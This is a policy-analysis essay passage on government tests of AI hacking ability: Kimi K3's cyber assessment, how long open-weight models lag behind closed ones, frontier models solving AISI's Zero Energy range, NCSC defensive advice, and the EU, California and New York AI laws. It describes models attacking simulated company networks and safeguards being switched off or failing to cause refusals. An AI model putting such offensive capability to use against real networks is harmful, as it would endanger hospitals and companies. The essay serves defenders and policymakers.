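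Factories could leave the inventory by using less of a chemical, which reduced the hazard at least slightly. If AI developers had to publish only the results they already had, they could avoid bad publicity by testing less, which would not reduce any hazard. A disclosure rule for AI would therefore have to require developers to run the tests as well as publish the results.

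## How governments and defenders have acted on such results

Governments and defenders usually cannot withhold a dangerous model, because someone else owns it. They can test it, warn people, repair their own systems and change the law. They have the fewest options when a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can enforce safeguards on the copies. In July 2026 the British and American governments tested a model a few days before its developer published the weights.

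### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how well the model could hack. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

One test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The other was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", where the attacker can run any program on the target.

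The table compares K3 with the best American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The overall ExploitBench score for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
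| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Nobody was defending the test network, which was also true of AISI's other ranges at the time.

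One success in ten attempts still matters because criminals can keep trying. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time, someone who uses it to attack 22 similar networks has about a 90% chance of getting into at least one. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with those safeguards on. The table therefore exaggerates how much a criminal would gain by choosing an American model. K3 may be more useful to a criminal despite being weaker, because it is less likely to refuse.

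GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, is the better comparison for judging what the release of K3's weights would add. K3 got six steps further on average, so its release made things somewhat worse for defenders, even though K3 was well behind the best models.

The Decoder suggests a reason K3 did better on general benchmarks than on hacking. American officials had accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, meaning it trained K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained few examples of hacking. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of its dangerous abilities to open models. But the allegation is disputed, and Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

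### What Moonshot and Washington did

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to Just Security. It had announced this schedule before the test, so the result had no visible effect on the release. TechInformed reports that the licence lets people use, modify and share the model. Some businesses that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry Moonshot's branding. These terms protect Moonshot's business, and a criminal would ignore them.

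The US government reacted strongly to K3, but mainly over the alleged copying. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, made the accusation on 22 July, the day before the assessment appeared. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned of sanctions if the government confirmed the theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials defended open-weight models in general that same week. The threatened sanctions would have punished Moonshot for how it made K3, regardless of K3's capabilities.

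China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. American companies also opposed broad restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter arguing that open models are vital for security and innovation. The letter began with 25 organisations, and Caixin Global counted 132 within days, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

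The letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but these models also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used them that month to defend itself against OpenAI's models. A defender can run an open model privately, adapt it to the job, and rely on it not changing.

The US government had already shown that it might not act against Chinese developers even when officials recommended it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and over 100 other firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In August, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* described the government as still weighing restrictions on Chinese models.

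The K3 result had one documented use in Congress. Khanna (2026) cited the safeguards finding in an August letter to the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI. He complained that CAISI had stopped publishing tests of how Chinese models manipulate content. He was using one evaluation to ask for more, which does not by itself reduce the danger.

Comparing K3 with American models may also have led people to read the result as a score in a race. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had done this with earlier tests of DeepSeek's models, presenting them in an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". A hospital needs to know whether a model can break into its network, and it can't learn that from the model's rank.

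### The gap between closed and open models as lead time

Shortly before the K3 assessment, AISI had published an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simple method:

1. Give an open model a set of hacking tests.
2. Find the earlier closed model that did about equally well on them.
3. Count the months between the two release dates.

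GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February on 70 short hacking tasks, a gap of four months. On the cyber ranges it matched a model from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February, so two institutes' tests support the shorter estimate.

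AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks. It also did little elicitation on the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the unusually large improvement that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders lead time. That time matters because nobody can enforce safeguards once an open model has the same ability as a closed one. CAISI notes that this is true however well the open model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. A warning based on a closed model can therefore help people prepare for an open model that doesn't exist yet.

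Defenders can prepare more if they start sooner. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to replace its vulnerable software and works at a steady pace once it hears the warning. The table shows how much of the work it finishes before an equivalent open model appears.

| Gap between closed and open models | Hospital starts at once | Hospital starts two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 83% | 67% |
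| 7 months | 58% | 42% |
| 4 months | 33% | 17% |

A two-month delay reduces the work the hospital completes by the same amount in every row, but when the gap is four months, that amount is half the total. The hospital can do better than these figures if it replaces its most exposed systems first.

AISI counts lead time from the closed model's release date, so testing before release adds to it. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, 27 days before the first customers got the model. Testing an open model after its release adds no lead time for that model. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after it became available for anyone to download.

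The lead time can also be shorter than the average gap. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and K3 completed it once in July, about three months later. K3 was much less reliable, but an attacker may need only one success. Someone might also steal a closed model's weights or get past its safeguards before any open model catches up.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run, so attackers can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a long run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. By that estimate, one Opus run cost as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs, although DeepSeek was the weakest of the three on that range.

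### The cyber range that two models solved

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a much larger advance. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find, so a model has to discover a weakness the designers did not know about.

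Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running known attacks, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

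AISI spent five months building the range, and the two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected it to last much longer. A range that one model never solves and the next always solves cannot show how quickly models improved in between, or how much further they could go. Time and cost can still show differences that success rates don't. The newer Astra needed a little over a third of the time and money that the older one did.

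KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes other limits of the result. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The range is smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped design the range and responded the same day. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) addresses all organisations, including those that don't use AI. The agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any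 well-defended organisation.

The NCSC gave technical staff three priorities. The first was to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet and patch the rest within hours. The second was to take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. The third was to improve security across the rest of the organisation, for example with stronger logins and tested backups.

Patching quickly matters because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose they need one day to turn a newly published patch into a working attack. A company that installs patches after 14 days is exposed to that attack for 13 days, while one that installs them within hours is not exposed. But patching this fast gives staff less time to check whether a patch will break something, which is a serious concern in a hospital.

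The advice was not new, as the NCSC admitted, and it would still help against human hackers if AISI's test had overstated the danger.

The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027. This roughly fits AISI's estimate that they trail by four to seven months. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in November, so comparable open models would arrive between January and June 2027. But the past gap may not hold for such a large advance.

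### Whether defenders changed anything

The clearest change is among software makers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that they had been issuing patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month.

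The warnings probably don't explain most of this. Software makers issue more patches when someone finds more flaws, and AI models were finding huge numbers of them. Defenders' access to the models may therefore have led to more patches than any published test score did. But Anthropic gave defenders early access because it had discovered what Mythos Preview could do.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Earlier in the year, the NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) had told organisations to get ready for a large number of patches. But a record number of patches doesn't show that hospitals and companies became quicker at installing them, and a hospital that used to install ten a month may fall behind if it receives fifty.

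Other evidence suggests many organisations were still badly prepared in November. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, reports a survey in which members of parliament warned that the country was unprepared, after a House of Lords committee criticised the government's preparations. Politicians' opinions are a poor measure of security, and an agency that wants more investment has a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, none of this suggests the earlier warnings had worked well.

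Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow faster than automated defences. Basic precautions would still help against some of these attacks. Martin reports that when models reached real systems during tests that summer, most of them got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

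### What the law requires after a result

A dangerous result has different legal consequences in the EU, California and New York. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act place most of their duties on large developers of frontier models.

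| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Testing | Required, including adversarial tests | Required through the developer's own published framework | Similar to California |
| Disclosure of results | To the Commission on request | Public summary when the developer deploys the model | Similar to California |
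| Reports of serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, and the company has no adequate safeguard. The EU's AI Act requires it to assess and mitigate the risk, which it can do by keeping the model off the market. If the company releases the model anyway, the European Commission can run its own evaluation, demand protections and have the model withdrawn. The company does not need permission before release, so the Commission may act only after customers have the model.

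In California, the company must publish a summary of what it found and follow its own safety framework. If it promised in the framework to withhold a model this dangerous, releasing the model breaks the law. If it made no such promise, it can disclose the danger and release the model. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 turns companies' if-then commitments into legal duties, which is an improvement on promises that nobody can enforce. But because the law enforces only what companies have promised, it gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons.

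New York nearly adopted a stricter law than California's. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have applied directly when an evaluation found a dangerous capability that had no mitigation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

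Only the EU's law can therefore force a developer to withdraw a model it cannot make safe. Its fines can also be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the US government permanent authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used K3, a Chinese model, to argue for lighter rules. On this view, US approval rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies ignored them.

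Sacks is right that American regulators can't directly control what a Chinese company publishes. But if an American model is four to seven months ahead, blocking it for two months gives defenders time before anyone has the ability and still leaves the American company ahead.

Even the EU's powers would do little about K3 now. Moonshot published the weights six days before the Commission could begin to enforce its rules. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and probably counts as a systemic-risk model, a category that the Act's open-source exemptions do not cover. The Commission could try to make Moonshot withdraw K3 from the European market, and companies in Europe might then stop offering it. But the Commission could not delete the copies that people had already downloaded.

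A proposal published by Just Security would let AI models, including Chinese open-weight ones, into a market only after they pass safety assessments. A ban on selling K3 would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, since criminals can download the weights from anywhere. The proposal makes more sense as an incentive, because a developer that wants foreign business customers would have a reason to test its next model and add what safeguards it can before releasing it.

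### Evidence that any of this prevented harm

Evaluations can lead to warnings. For example, the NCSC's December announcement followed directly from AISI's result, gave practical advice, and came months before the agency expects open models to catch up.

There is much less evidence that a result has changed a binding rule. All three laws predate the tests of K3 and Zero Energy, and the American threats against Moonshot were about copying. By early December, the K3 finding had been public for more than four months, but the Zero Energy result was only a few days old and could hardly have changed a law yet.

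It is hardest to show that harm was avoided. Martin reported in both September and early November that observers had not yet seen attacks rise along with the number of newly discovered flaws. The patches might have been working, or attackers might not yet have learned to use the new models. Later in November the NCSC reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

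That rise doesn't show that the warnings failed either. If attacks would have doubled without any warning, but better defences held the increase to 40%, the public would see only the 40% increase.

Researchers could learn more by comparing organisations, as Bennear and Olmstead did with water suppliers. The NCSC could record which organisations began patching within hours of its December warning, count how many of them were breached over the next year, and compare them with similar organisations that carried on as before. Organisations that respond quickly probably have better security to begin with, so the researchers would need to compare each group's record before and after the warning. They would also need to start soon, because the NCSC expects comparable open models within about a year.
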